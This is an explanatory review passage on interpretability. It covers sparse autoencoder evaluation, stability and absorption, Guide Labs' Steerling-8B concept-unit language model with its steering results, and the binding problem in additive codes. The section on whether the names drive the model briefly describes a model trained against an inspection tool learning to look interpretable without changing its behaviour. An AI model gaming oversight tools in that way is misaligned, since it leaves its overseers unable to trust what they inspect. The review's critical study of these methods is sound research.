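Most evaluations on large language models rely on indirect scores, and some of these barely distinguish trained codes from random baselines. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), whose results Shi and colleagues review, froze either the encoder or the reference vectors at their random starting values, or let the reference vectors move only slightly, and trained everything else. Descriptions of the resulting units scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained codes. The baselines scored 0.69, compared with 0.72, for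 finding a named concept with a single unit, and 0.73, compared with 0.72, for changing one fact in the model's output without disturbing others.

Reference vectors that have hardly learned anything can therefore pass these tests. The baselines were only partly random, since their other parts could adapt, and they did worse on other tests. With five units per concept instead of one, they scored 3 to 8% lower than trained codes. A code with random reference vectors also gave much poorer control than trained codes over which of two people GPT-2 small predicts a sentence will name next. Trained reference vectors matter for some purposes, but a convincing description of a unit is weak evidence that it is one of the network's own features.

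Some tests also score correct codes below some trained ones. In an audit that Shi and colleagues summarise, Chanin (2026) built a code from 4,096 of the 16,384 true vectors in a simulation and gave it their exact activities. On SAEBench's test of removing a misleading cue from a classifier, 11 of 35 trained codes scored higher than this code.

### Repairs to the code

Nelson and colleagues wanted two training runs to produce nearly the same vectors and activities, a more modest goal than finding true features. They regard this agreement as a bare minimum, since two different explanations of one mechanism can't both be right. They made three changes to the TopK code.

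The first change allows negative activities and keeps the k largest in absolute value, because ordinary codes often use two units for opposite vectors where one would do. The second penalizes overlap among units likely to be active together. For each input, it sums the squared dot products between the reference vectors of the 2k units with the strongest responses, then divides by the number of units. The third replaces the one-step encoder with five steps, each correcting the activities from the previous step.

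Nelson and colleagues proved that two codes with low error must nearly agree if the overlap is small enough and the activities are varied enough. While checking the proof by computer, they found that one assumption about variety was too weak and replaced it. Another assumption, that no two units are always active together, applies to the units of the trained code rather than the network's features, so a code can satisfy it by absorption. If every run merges "starts with S" into "short" in the same way, the code is stable but still misleading about the word. The theorem is about uniqueness, and Nelson and colleagues say they cannot claim to recover a true underlying process.

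They tested the changes on synthetic activations with 4,096 known vectors in 768 dimensions and on real activations from Pythia-160M. The table compares pairs of runs.

| Code | Synthetic: similarity of vectors | Synthetic: shared active units | Pythia: similarity of vectors | Pythia: shared active units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.61 | 11% | 0.81 | 40% |
| Negative activities allowed | 0.94 | 49% | 0.87 | 63% |
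| Also with overlap penalty | 0.93 | 49% | 0.86 | 53% |
| Also with five-step encoder | 0.999 | 99.7% | 0.80 | 38% |

The synthetic activities were negative as often as positive, so an ordinary TopK code would have needed twice as many units. Its poor result on them is therefore unsurprising. The five-step encoder solved the synthetic problem almost completely. Using the same reference vectors as the one-step encoder, a greedy search like the one in the previous section had already found much more consistent activities, which confirms that the one-step encoder was the problem.

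On Pythia, the same encoder had the lowest error of the four but was the least stable, which Nelson and colleagues suspect is because training gets stuck in different places. Allowing negative activities accounted for most of the gain on Pythia, and the overlap penalty reduced the agreement between active units. On activations from DINOv2, a vision model, the penalty improved the figure from 52% to 59%. Real activations evidently differ from sparse sums of random vectors in ways that matter for this problem.

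Gerasimov and colleagues tried a more direct repair. They pooled the units from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear and briefly trained the resulting code. Its reconstructions were about as good as an ordinary code's. They also list proposals by others, such as tying reference vectors to typical data points and training on text the language model itself has written.

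Other designs address absorption. In the LessWrong post's small simulations, tying the encoder weights to the reference vectors removed it. To stay inactive on "short", the unit for "starts with S" needs encoder weights such as s − t, which give 1 for s and 0 for s + t. Tied weights must equal the unit's reference vector s, which gives 1 in both cases, so the unit is active on "short" too. Matryoshka codes require the first few units to reconstruct the activation without the rest, which encourages those units to represent broad concepts. In SAEBench, larger codes had more absorption in every design except Matryoshka. *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges the units in a hierarchy.

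### Scaling as a repair

Peng and colleagues argue that such designs may be less necessary than they seem, because ordinary codes should recover both broad and narrow features if they are large enough and k is right. Their theory assumes that activations are exact sums of at most K features from a list of M, and that inputs cover every combination. They prove that any code with fewer than M units that reproduces every activation must sometimes use at least 2K active units. They also prove that even a code that is too small and only approximately accurate recovers the most common features.

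For the second result, let pᵢ be the fraction of inputs that contain feature i, and let T(m) be the sum of these fractions over all features less common than the m-th. A code with m units and close to the lowest possible error recovers feature i if pᵢ ≥ C·T(m), where C does not depend on m or M. Intuitively, getting feature i wrong must add more error than leaving out all the features the code has no room for. The guarantee is weak in practice. If the frequencies fall as 1/i² and C is 1, a code with 65,536 units is guaranteed to recover only about 256 features. Codes in the simulations recovered a much larger share.

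This theorem requires each feature to appear sometimes without each of the others, so it doesn't cover "short" and "starts with S". Peng and colleagues prove a separate version for a parent feature with two children, one of which is active at a time. If zₚ and z_c are the activities of a parent p and its child c, then for any number r

zₚp + z_c c = (zₚ + r z_c)p + z_c(c − r p).

The data therefore can't determine the child's vector. But when r is positive, both units are active on the same inputs as before, so their activity still correctly indicates which features are present. Setting r = −1 gives absorption, in which the child's vector becomes c + p and the parent's activity falls to zₚ − z_c. Peng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the child can be more active than the parent, which would make the parent's new activity negative. In the example of "short", both activities were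 always equal, so the identity allows absorption. The theorem can't establish whether the features of a real language model meet its assumption or behave like the example.

The experiments give the theory some support. For first letters, places and biological species, the units that best matched each level of the hierarchy were most accurate in codes with 65,536 or 131,072 units. In codes trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59% of reference vectors had a match, compared with at most 15% for principal components. These results come from embedding models, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing the internal activations of ordinary language models next. To show that small codes mix features, they also assumed that the units of the largest code were the true features, so they couldn't show whether those units are mixtures too.

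### Finding concepts nobody has named

For a concept that is known in advance, other methods usually work better than sparse autoencoders. Shi and colleagues review a comparison in which classifiers built on sparse codes did worse on average than simple probes, whether labelled data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the test data. In another comparison, prompting and fine-tuning steered a model's output better than sparse autoencoders did.

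The case for sparse autoencoders is stronger when researchers don't know which concepts to look for. A probe needs labels for a concept chosen in advance, while a sparse code suggests candidates without labels, and researchers can then check each one by other means. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, a 2025 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues, makes this distinction in its title. The unit for country names in court citations is useful if its description correctly predicts new cases, even if another seed would have missed it. Training with several seeds and sizes provides more candidates. Leask and colleagues also recommend trying several sizes, but to find the one that best suits the task. Schuster used sparse codes similarly on measurements of human bone marrow cells, matching units automatically to known biological processes.

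Paulo and Belrose likewise call a code's units a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a universal list. This view makes an independent check essential, because a plausible description isn't enough. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work in which sparse codes for transformers with random weights also produced units with plausible descriptions. Showing that a concept is absent is much harder than finding one. Verifying that a model has no feature for deceiving its user would require a complete list of its features, and a unit that was active every time its concept was present. Each run misses some units, so the list is incomplete, and absorption can keep a unit inactive in exactly the cases that matter.

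## Steerling-8B, a language model built around a sum of concept vectors

In February 2026, the AI company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and an additive code just before its output layer. Guide Labs trained the code together with the rest of the model, whereas an ordinary language model's training does not encourage it to use the units that a sparse autoencoder later finds in it. Guide Labs fixed the names of a quarter of the code's units before training began.

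Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 blank positions and fills them in over several steps, whereas most language models write one token at a time. At each blank position, its layers compute a vector h, the hidden state, which the output layer normally uses to score every token in the vocabulary.

### A sum with a remainder

The first design had no way round the code. As Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe it, two small networks read h and set activities between 0 and 1. One network handles the labelled units, with activities kᵢ and reference vectors Kᵢ. The other handles the discovered units, which have no names in advance, with activities uⱼ and reference vectors Uⱼ. The output layer received only the sum of their contributions,

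k̂ + û = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ,

so it lost anything in h that the units failed to reproduce.

The released model has a third part. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's technical report, define a residual ε = h − k̂ − û and pass the output layer

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε.

Substituting the definition of ε gives h̄ = h, as the paper acknowledges. So when the residual is kept, the output layer receives the same vector as it would without any units. Random reference vectors would also satisfy the equation, with a larger residual, and so would a sparse autoencoder on an ordinary model if its reconstruction error were added back. The fact that the sum is exact is therefore no evidence that the units matter. Whether they do depends on how training makes the model use them.

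### Thirty-three thousand names

To train units on named concepts, Guide Labs needed a list of concepts and text labelled with them. The June version of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how the company built both with a system called Atlas. Atlas cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, each a few sentences long, and had a language model attach short tags such as "video-games" or "how-to". It then sorted the roughly 14 million different tags into 80,000 groups by meaning, using the clustering method k-means, which is in effect an ordinary vector quantiser. After Atlas removed about 17,000 incoherent groups, named the rest and merged near-duplicates, 33,732 concepts remained, including about 130 for tone, demographic references and alignment.

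In one test, nine annotators saw only the words most typical of each of 100 concepts. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and were incoherent in 17%. In a second test, on 34 concepts, annotators rated how well different names fitted the words. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50, while names of similar but distinct concepts scored 2.72 or less. The Atlas names therefore fit their groups of words well, but some groups are too incoherent to name.

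A smaller model used the list to label the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks. An automated judge rated this model's labels on chunks held back from its training, and gave them an average relevance of 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means that the concept is at least minimally present. The labelled units therefore learn to match an imperfect description of the text.

### What training asks of the units

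A label applies to a chunk and doesn't indicate which of its tokens express the concept. If a unit has activities k₁, k₂, … at the blank tokens of a chunk, training treats

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…

as the probability that the concept appears somewhere among them, and penalises any difference from the label. One strongly active token is enough. But so is an activity of just 0.02 at each of 150 tokens, which gives a probability of 0.95. The label alone therefore doesn't teach a unit to pick out the right words.

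Missing labels cause a different problem. Ismail and colleagues regard an unlabelled concept as unknown rather than absent, but the formula still penalises activity in its unit. If Atlas labels a passage about a labrador with the breed but not with "dogs", training discourages the unit for dogs from activating on that passage. This resembles feature absorption in a sparse autoencoder, except that the labels cause it.

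The model is trained on three other objectives at the same time. The main one rewards it for predicting the blank tokens. A reconstruction objective trains the discovered units to supply whatever the correctly labelled units would leave out of h, and an independence objective penalises correlation between k̂ and û. Training also randomly deletes some of the residual, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so that the model can't rely on it completely.

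Training the model to predict the next word can cause concept leakage, in which a unit carries information that its label doesn't cover. A unit for sports, for example, could learn to take slightly different activities for text about men and text about women if that improved the predictions. To limit this, Guide Labs often replaced the model's own activities with the correct labels during training. It gradually phased out these replacements, because no labels are supplied when the model is in use. The last stage of training also limited each position to 32 labelled and 128 discovered units, so an account of one token's score has at most 160 entries plus the residual.

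Because the names are fixed in advance, a given concept has the same unit in every training run, whereas many units of a sparse autoencoder depend on the random seed. The roughly 100,000 discovered units don't have names fixed in advance. To save memory, Guide Labs builds all the reference vectors for these units from 256 shared directions, so a great many combinations of activities produce the same û. The prediction, reconstruction and independence objectives depend on the discovered units only through û, so they don't distinguish between these combinations. The limit of 128 rules out some of them, but only late in training.

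Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) criticises sparse autoencoders for the same kind of ambiguity, but the discovered units have it too. Guide Labs names these units by the tokens whose scores they raise most. Some respond to British spelling, some to typing errors, and one to words for "you" in six languages. Most labelled units score around 0.35 to 0.45 on a coherence measure calculated from the model's vectors, while most discovered ones score around 0.20 to 0.30. A language model that judged how crisp the concepts were gave both groups about 7 or 8 out of 10.

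### Reading a token's score

The output layer holds one vector W_y for each token y, and the token's score is the dot product of W_y with h̄. Since h̄ is a sum, so is the score:

score of y = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y.

Call Kᵢ·W_y the unit's output weight for the token. If two units have activities 2 and 0.5 and output weights 1.5 and −1, they add 3 and −0.5 to the score. A residual share of 0.2 brings the total to 2.7. (Steerling's activities never exceed 1, but the arithmetic is the same.)

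This requires the last step to be linear. Many language models rescale the hidden state to a standard size just before the output layer. If Steerling did this after forming the sum, silencing one unit would change the scale of every other contribution, so the total would no longer fall by just that unit's share. Madsen and colleagues describe the output layer as linear and show no rescaling between the sum and that layer.

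The shares, however, are shares of a score, not of a probability. The model turns scores into probabilities by comparing all tokens, so a unit that added 3 to every token's score would leave the probabilities unchanged. Also, silencing a unit lowers the score by its share only if the residual ε is held fixed. Recalculating ε from its definition would add back exactly what the unit had contributed.

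For a longer passage, Guide Labs adds up each unit's shares across its tokens. In one example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The leading units for part of the answer include some related to its subject, "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets", and others related to its style and format, "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address".

### How much goes through the residual

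A model could satisfy all these formulas while sending nearly everything important through ε. To check, Madsen and colleagues calculate

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

and average it over predictions. They report 0.876 for the finished model. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post that announced the release, put the figure at over 84%. (These and all the other results for the model are the company's own measurements.)

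The residual's share therefore looks like an eighth, but the measure can understate the residual's importance because it uses absolute values. If the labelled units add 10, the discovered units subtract 9 and the residual adds 1, the total is 2 and the residual supplies half of it, yet the measure is 0.95, which puts the residual's share at 5%. The measure also counts labelled and discovered units together, so a high value doesn't mean that most of the score comes from named concepts.

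The residual can change the choice of token even when it makes up only a small share of each score. Suppose token A gets 9 from the units and 1 from the residual, while token B gets 9.5 from the units and nothing from the residual. A scores higher, 10 to 9.5, but without the residual B would have scored higher.

Removing the residual avoids these accounting problems. When Guide Labs removed it from the trained model, scores on several benchmarks changed only slightly. This is the best evidence that the units carry most of the information the model needs, at least for those tasks, but it also doesn't separate the contribution of labelled units from that of discovered ones.

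Training without a residual from the start went much worse. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter network, Madsen and colleagues found that accuracy at choosing the sensible continuation of a passage levelled off at about 31% without the residual and 36% with it, where guessing gives 25%, so they kept the residual. Ismail and colleagues, however, had reported almost no loss of accuracy from the earlier design, which had no residual. The compression of the discovered units to 256 directions might explain the difference. In the later tests, the compression lowered the units' share from about 0.90 to 0.80 and made the model rely more on the residual, so removing the residual would do more harm.

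### What the model can do

Steerling-8B averages 51.6 on seven standard benchmarks. Among models of similar size, LLaMA 2 7B averages 48.2, LLaMA 3 8B 60.0 and OLMo 2 7B 67.3. The six comparison models, all from 2025 or earlier, average 57.8. According to Madsen and colleagues, they used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training as Steerling-8B.

That comparison mixes the effect of the concept units with differences in data and design. Madsen and colleagues therefore also trained smaller networks with and without the units, and concluded that the units reduce performance by a small amount that doesn't grow with scale. The largest of these runs used about 1/250 of Steerling's computation, so the effect at Steerling's size is an extrapolation.

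The labelled units detect their concepts in new text with an AUC of 96.2%, which means that a unit scores a random passage with its label higher than a random passage without it about 96% of the time. A language model rated how well the tokens each labelled unit promotes fit the unit's name, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger networks detect concepts better and separate labelled from discovered units more cleanly, while more training data makes the promoted tokens fit the names better.

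### Steering

If a unit's reference vector represents its concept, adding more of that vector should make the model write about the concept. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested this on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Adding the vector raised a judge's score for the concept's presence from 0.015 to 0.783, but lowered the score for text quality from 1.633 to 1.371.

The technical report's comparison is less favorable because it includes a simple alternative, naming and describing the concept in the prompt. A judge scored text on 72 concepts from 0 to 2, first for the model before its last stage of training and then for steering after that stage. The harmonic mean is high only if both scores are high.

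| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before last stage, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Before last stage, concept in prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Before last stage, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After last stage, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but at the cost of worse text.

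Guide Labs steers the model by adding a concept's reference vector to the hidden state in several layers before the sum. In the model before its last stage, the matching unit stayed almost inactive for about a third of the concepts, no matter how much of its vector the researchers added. Evidently, the earlier layers can use a different vector for a concept than the one its unit contributes at the output.

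Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the absence of such additions during training, so they included them in the last stage. They rewarded each unit for becoming active when they added its vector, and rewarded the model for then producing words typical of the concept. Steering improved, but it also became weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because Guide Labs had trained the model to produce the response being tested.

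Guide Labs has also tried steering as a safety measure. Its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes a method that either silences units linked to harmful answers or replaces units' activities with those that accompany the sentence "I cannot help with that." The paper reports that the method cut the rate of harmful answers to harmful prompts from 80% to 29%. Changing the activities clearly affects the output, but the test used only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show whether the method would also make the model refuse harmless ones.

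### Do the names describe what drives the model?

Soon after the release, a forum writer called simulus published *Steerling-8B*, a short critical post with the same title as the company's announcement. Simulus argued that training activities to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The post compares this to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the tool people use to inspect it. A model trained this way may learn to score well on the tool without changing what it does.

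The June version of the technical report comes closest to a reply by distinguishing two kinds of faithfulness. An account is *causally* faithful if it correctly predicts how changing a unit affects the output, and *semantically* faithful if the unit's name correctly describes what the unit encodes. The sum is meant to ensure causal faithfulness. Training with labels is meant to ensure semantic faithfulness, though the report acknowledges that leakage can prevent this. For example, a sports unit that also carries information about gender still adds exactly what the account states, but its name describes only part of what it encodes.

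This partly answers the objection. The units' contributions enter the score, and the small effect of removing the residual suggests that together they account for most of it. But whether a particular name is right is again the question of correspondence, and high detection scores can't settle it, because the units were trained to detect their labels. The match between names and promoted tokens is better evidence. It averaged 3.73 even before the last stage of training, when no objective had directly targeted it. A harder test would be to silence one named unit at a time during ordinary writing and check that the text changes as expected from the name and in no other way.

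Even perfect names for the units wouldn't explain how the model computes an answer. The two small networks read the activities from h, which the earlier layers have already computed. If the model correctly multiplies 17 by 24, the last layer might show active units for arithmetic and for three-digit numbers, but the earlier layers did the multiplication. An account of the score would list what those units contributed without explaining how the model got the answer.

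Ismail and colleagues also trace a unit's activity back to the prompt, using a method called integrated gradients. It replaces a prompt token with a blank, moves gradually from the blank to the real token, and adds up the effect on the unit's activity along the way. This shows which words in the prompt influenced the unit, but not how the layers in between processed them. In the June version, they therefore promise faithful answers to specific questions about attribution, "not a global claim about every neuron or attention head".

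### Earlier models with a sum inside

Guide Labs took the basic idea from *concept bottleneck models*, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020 for classification. Such a model might first estimate labelled attributes of a bird, such as wing colour, and then predict the species from a weighted sum of those attributes. The original design has no residual, so information outside the named concepts can reach the prediction only by leaking into their activities. It suits tasks for which people can list everything relevant in advance, which nobody can do for language in general. In 2024, Ismail and colleagues added a channel for unlabelled concepts in models that generate data, and Steerling's discovered units continue that approach.

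*Backpack language models*, which Hewitt and colleagues proposed in 2023, take their units from the words of the text. Every token in the vocabulary has several fixed "sense vectors". The network computes a weight for each sense of each word so far, and a linear output layer scores the next token from the weighted sum. Each contribution therefore comes from a known word in the text, though someone has to examine the senses to name them. As in Steerling, a complex network sets the weights, and the sum doesn't show how it arrived at them.

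*Codebook features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) also uses sums in the earlier layers. At many points in the network, it replaces the hidden state with the sum of the few stored vectors most similar to it. Each chosen vector has an activity of 1, so this is a vector quantiser with several winners. There is no residual, so nothing bypasses the chosen vectors at those points, and a researcher can follow which of them are active from layer to layer. But the stored vectors start without names, and the ordinary network layers between the sums still need a separate explanation.

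## Coloured shapes and what a sum leaves out

Suppose an additive code has four units, one each for red, blue, square and circle. A picture of a red square and a blue circle activates all four, and so does a picture of a blue square and a red circle. If the activities are the same for both pictures, the sums are the same too, whatever the reference vectors are. Every unit matches something in the picture, and we know exactly what each one added to the sum, but we can't tell from the sum which colour goes with which shape.

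This is the *binding problem*. It doesn't arise with a single object, because the only colour must belong to the only shape. It gets worse quickly with more objects, since five colours can be paired with five shapes in 120 ways, all with the same sum. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) applies this to systems that match pictures to captions by comparing vectors. If a caption's vector depends only on which words it contains, captions with the right and wrong pairings match every picture equally well, however good the image encoder is.

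Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much of the pairing of colour and shape a real network keeps. They drew pictures of 18 objects, using eight possible colours and eight shapes, and trained classifiers to identify the objects from the internal vectors of DINOv2-Large, a vision model. Listing the objects in a picture takes 39.9 bits of information on average. The best classifier using only the single vector that summarises the image recovered 48.5% of this information, and another recovered 92.2% from the full set of vectors for image patches.

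They then subtracted the information about which colours and shapes were present, leaving only the pairing. A linear classifier found 0.8% of that in the summary vector, while one that could multiply the vector's entries together found 37.9%. (A classifier finding the pairing doesn't show that the network uses it, as Huang and colleagues point out.)

### A unit for every pair, or a slot for every object

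The most direct remedy is a joint code, with one unit for red squares, another for red circles and so on. Eight colours and eight shapes then need 64 units instead of 16. The pairing is easy to read, but the code no longer has a unit for red, so someone who wants to find everything red has to know which eight of the 64 units to check.

Sparse autoencoders can learn such units without being designed to, because their training favours one active unit over two. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a unit for "red triangle" as an example. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a post on LessWrong, reports units like this for synthetic data inspired by an earlier post about coloured shapes.

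Having a unit for each pair is not quite enough. If the vector for a red square is just red plus square, and likewise for the other pairs, the two scenes still have the same sum. They differ only if

v(red square) − v(red circle) ≠ v(blue square) − v(blue circle).

Turning a square into a circle must therefore change the vector differently for red objects than for blue ones, which is an interaction between colour and shape.

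CLIP, a model that gives images and captions vectors in a shared space, has some of this interaction. Its vector for a scene is roughly a sum of object vectors, which *How can embedding models bind concepts?* splits into vectors for single concepts. For captions, the concept vectors explained up to 84% of the variance in scene vectors, and whole-object vectors explained up to 92%. After the researchers subtracted the concept vectors, a classifier's accuracy at naming the concepts fell from 100% to 6%, but it still named the objects 99% of the time, so the remainder contains information about how the concepts are paired.

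CLIP seems to have learned this extra part separately for each combination. When the researchers trained other networks to predict CLIP's image vectors from a list of concepts, the predictions for unseen combinations identified the right objects at most 20% of the time.

Slots keep the pairing by keeping the sums separate, with red + square in one slot and blue + circle in another. Colours and shapes can still have separate units, but "red is active" now means little unless we know which slot it is active in. Slots usually have no fixed order either, so a reader has to match them up from one picture to the next. DINOv2's patch vectors work rather like slots tied to places in the picture, which is probably why Huang and colleagues could read so much of the pairing from them. Their classifier nearly always gave the most weight to a patch showing the object in question.

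### Binding before adding

It is also possible to fit the pairing into one sum by changing the vectors before adding them. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, survey ways of doing this. Their example is a duck perched on a capybara, which has the same plain sum as a capybara perched on a duck. One fix is to choose two matrices A and B and represent the scene as

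A × duck + B × capybara.

If A and B are random rotations in a large space, A × duck and B × duck point in nearly unrelated directions, so a reader who knows both matrices can tell which animal is on top. The matrices act as slots that share one space. For the coloured shapes, though, they would give the same scene different codes depending on which object we listed first.

Multiplying the vectors avoids this. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) uses the fraction 3/7 to describe the best-known scheme, Smolensky's *tensor product representation* (1990). The numbers 3 and 7 are *fillers*, and numerator and denominator are their *roles*. Without roles, 3/7 and 7/3 would have the same code. To bind a filler to its role, we multiply every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector, which gives a table of numbers. We then add the tables for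 all the pairs.

Suppose red is (1,1), blue is (1,−1), square is (3,1) and circle is (1,2). The plain sum is (6,3) for both scenes. Binding red to square gives a table whose two rows are both (3,1), because both entries of red are 1. Binding blue to circle gives the rows (1,2) and (−1,−2). Adding the tables gives the first line below, and the same steps for the other scene give the second.

| Scene | First row | Second row |
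| --- | --- | --- |
| Red square and blue circle | (4,3) | (2,−1) |
| Blue square and red circle | (4,3) | (−2,1) |

Both scenes have the same first row, square plus circle, because both colours start with 1. The second row depends on which shape has which colour. To find the red shape, we weight the rows by the entries of red and add them. For the first scene this gives (4,3) + (2,−1) = (6,2), which is twice the vector for square. Weighting by blue gives (4,3) − (2,−1) = (2,4), which is twice circle. In the other scene, red gives twice circle and blue gives twice square. These results are exact because the two colour vectors are at right angles.

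The result is still an additive code, with one table per pair as its reference vectors. But here 16 stored vectors generate all 64 tables, so an unseen combination already has a code. However, a reader needs the colour vectors to ask the question, and the tables are large, with a million entries for vectors of length 1,000. *Vector symbolic architectures*, a family of such schemes, mostly compress the result back to the original length, which makes the answers noisy. One common compression method, circular convolution, adds up the table's entries along wrapped diagonals.

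Networks can learn to combine concept vectors by multiplying them. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* reports training small models from scratch on synthetic scenes and testing them on scenes made entirely of unseen objects. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy on the unseen ones went from below chance to nearly perfect as the share of objects seen in training rose from 30% to 40%. A formula that only added concept vectors could predict which concepts these models would recognise, but not which objects. Including products of concept vectors fixed that. The formula with products failed on CLIP's vectors, so CLIP evidently pairs concepts in a messier way.

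### When comparison recovers the members

*Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2017) shows how much noise such codes can tolerate. Each symbol has a random vector. To find which symbols are in a sum, one takes the dot product of the sum with each symbol's vector and looks for large values.

If we add ten random vectors of plus and minus ones in 1,000 dimensions, we can test whether a given vector is among them by taking its dot product with the sum. A member's dot product with itself contributes exactly 1,000. Each of the other nine adds a random amount with mean 0 and variance 1,000, so a member's score has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of √9,000, or about 95. A vector that isn't in the sum has a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. A cut-off of 500 is at least five standard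 deviations from either mean, so errors are very rare.

With M vectors in N dimensions, the ratio of signal to noise is √(N/M), which is 10 in this example and drops to 3.2 with 100 vectors. Frady and colleagues' formula then implies that a network storing a sequence of 100 letters and spaces would retrieve each character correctly about 85% of the time. (The network keeps the order by transforming each vector according to its position before adding it.) Lengthening the list of possible symbols reduces accuracy much less, because the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. The capacity is about half a bit per dimension, and training the vectors instead of choosing them at random didn't increase it.

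All this assumes that the reader has the list, which someone training a sparse autoencoder is still trying to discover. The vectors also have to be close to independent, which is doubtful for learned concepts, since related concepts often have similar vectors.

Comparison can recover which colour goes with which shape only if each colour vector was bound to its shape vector before the pairs were summed. Vectors of plus and minus ones can be bound by multiplying them entry by entry. Multiplying by red again undoes the binding, since each entry of red times itself is 1. So if we multiply the sum for "red square and blue circle" by red, the first pair turns back into square and the second stays scrambled. The result scores 1,000 against square, with interference of about 32, and close to zero against circle.

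### One vector per factor

Korchemnyi, Kovalev and Panov (2024), in *Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images*, built an image model, ArSyD, on bound random vectors. It is a variation on the *disentangled representation*, a code in which each coordinate describes one factor behind the image, such as colour or size. To recolour an object in the usual kind, one changes a single number, after finding out which number it is. ArSyD gives each factor a whole vector, as long as the code for the object itself. With ⊛ for circular convolution, the object's code is

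O = shape ⊛ cylinder + colour ⊛ red + size ⊛ large + …

No single coordinate of O means anything, but each term of the sum does.

The random vectors stay fixed. An encoder represents each factor's value as a weighted average of the vectors on that factor's list, and a decoder turns O into an image. The training images come in pairs that differ in one factor, and each pair is labelled with that factor. The program swaps the pair's two values for that factor, and the decoder is trained to draw each image from the other's altered code. The terms therefore match the factors because of the labels, not because the code is a sum. The labels don't give the factor's values, so no particular vector on the colour list has to stand for red.

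Korchemnyi and colleagues compared ArSyD with two standard disentangling models, BetaVAE and FactorVAE, on 100,000 pairs of flat shapes from the dSprites data set and 10,000 pairs of rendered objects from CLEVR. On dSprites they measured how well the redrawn shapes overlapped the originals. On CLEVR they used FID, which measures how far the redrawn images as a group are from the real ones, and two scores of their own. For these scores, they changed one unit of the code (a coordinate, or a factor's vector in ArSyD) and used classifiers to detect which properties of the image had changed. "Modularity" is lower if changing the unit always affects the same property, and "compactness" is lower if each change affects close to one property.

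| Measure | BetaVAE | FactorVAE | ArSyD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dSprites: overlap (higher is better) | 96.4% | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| CLEVR: FID (lower is better) | 130 | 116 | 94 |
| CLEVR: modularity (lower is better) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.10 |
| CLEVR: compactness (lower is better) | 2.74 | 4.35 | 1.88 |

ArSyD redraws images better but has the worst modularity score, although it was designed to separate factors. Even on compactness, the number of properties that changed differed from the ideal of one by nearly two on average. Classifier errors probably explain some of this, because at this code length the classifiers identified an object's horizontal position correctly only 37% of the time. The FID is also uncertain, since it varied by about 19 between runs and the paper reports 103 in its text but 94 in its table. The comparison favours ArSyD because the standard versions of the other two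 models are trained without information about which factor differs.

In the sample images, swapping colour, size or material worked well, but swapping position caused problems on CLEVR, and swapping orientation on dSprites distorted the shape. The user has to fix the number of factors in advance and needs suitable pairs of images. Korchemnyi and colleagues also tried real photographs of celebrities' faces, but they show only example pictures and call them preliminary.

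ArSyD's binding doesn't solve the problem of the coloured shapes, because it binds red to "colour" and square to "shape". If we added the codes of two objects, both scenes would again have the same sum. For scenes with several objects, Korchemnyi and colleagues add slots. The decoder is nonlinear, so the terms add up to the code but not to the picture.

### Echoes and dark matter

If language models bind concepts in any of these ways, a sparse autoencoder may give a misleading picture of them. Wattenberg and Viégas describe two ways this could happen.

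A sparse autoencoder could find several directions for the same concept. Suppose a layer stores the current word's vector x together with a transformed copy of the previous word's vector y, as x + Ay. If there are m concepts, the autoencoder will find 2m directions, v and Av for each concept v. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates, Av, *echo features*. They could mislead anyone who tries to control the model. A classifier might detect toxic text through Av while the model's next word depends mostly on v, so removing Av would have little effect on what the model writes.

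Other features, called "dark matter", could stay hidden from a sparse autoencoder. Multiplicative binding turns m concepts into as many as m² pairs, or a million for 1,000 concepts. "Inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough for a sparse autoencoder to find, but "inspiring architecture" may be too rare for it to find the pair. A model could also bind by reference. In "The cup is blue and the bowl is green", it could attach one arbitrary tag to "cup" and "blue" and another to "bowl" and "green". Only the match between tags would matter, so their directions could differ from text to text, leaving a sparse autoencoder no consistent pattern to learn.

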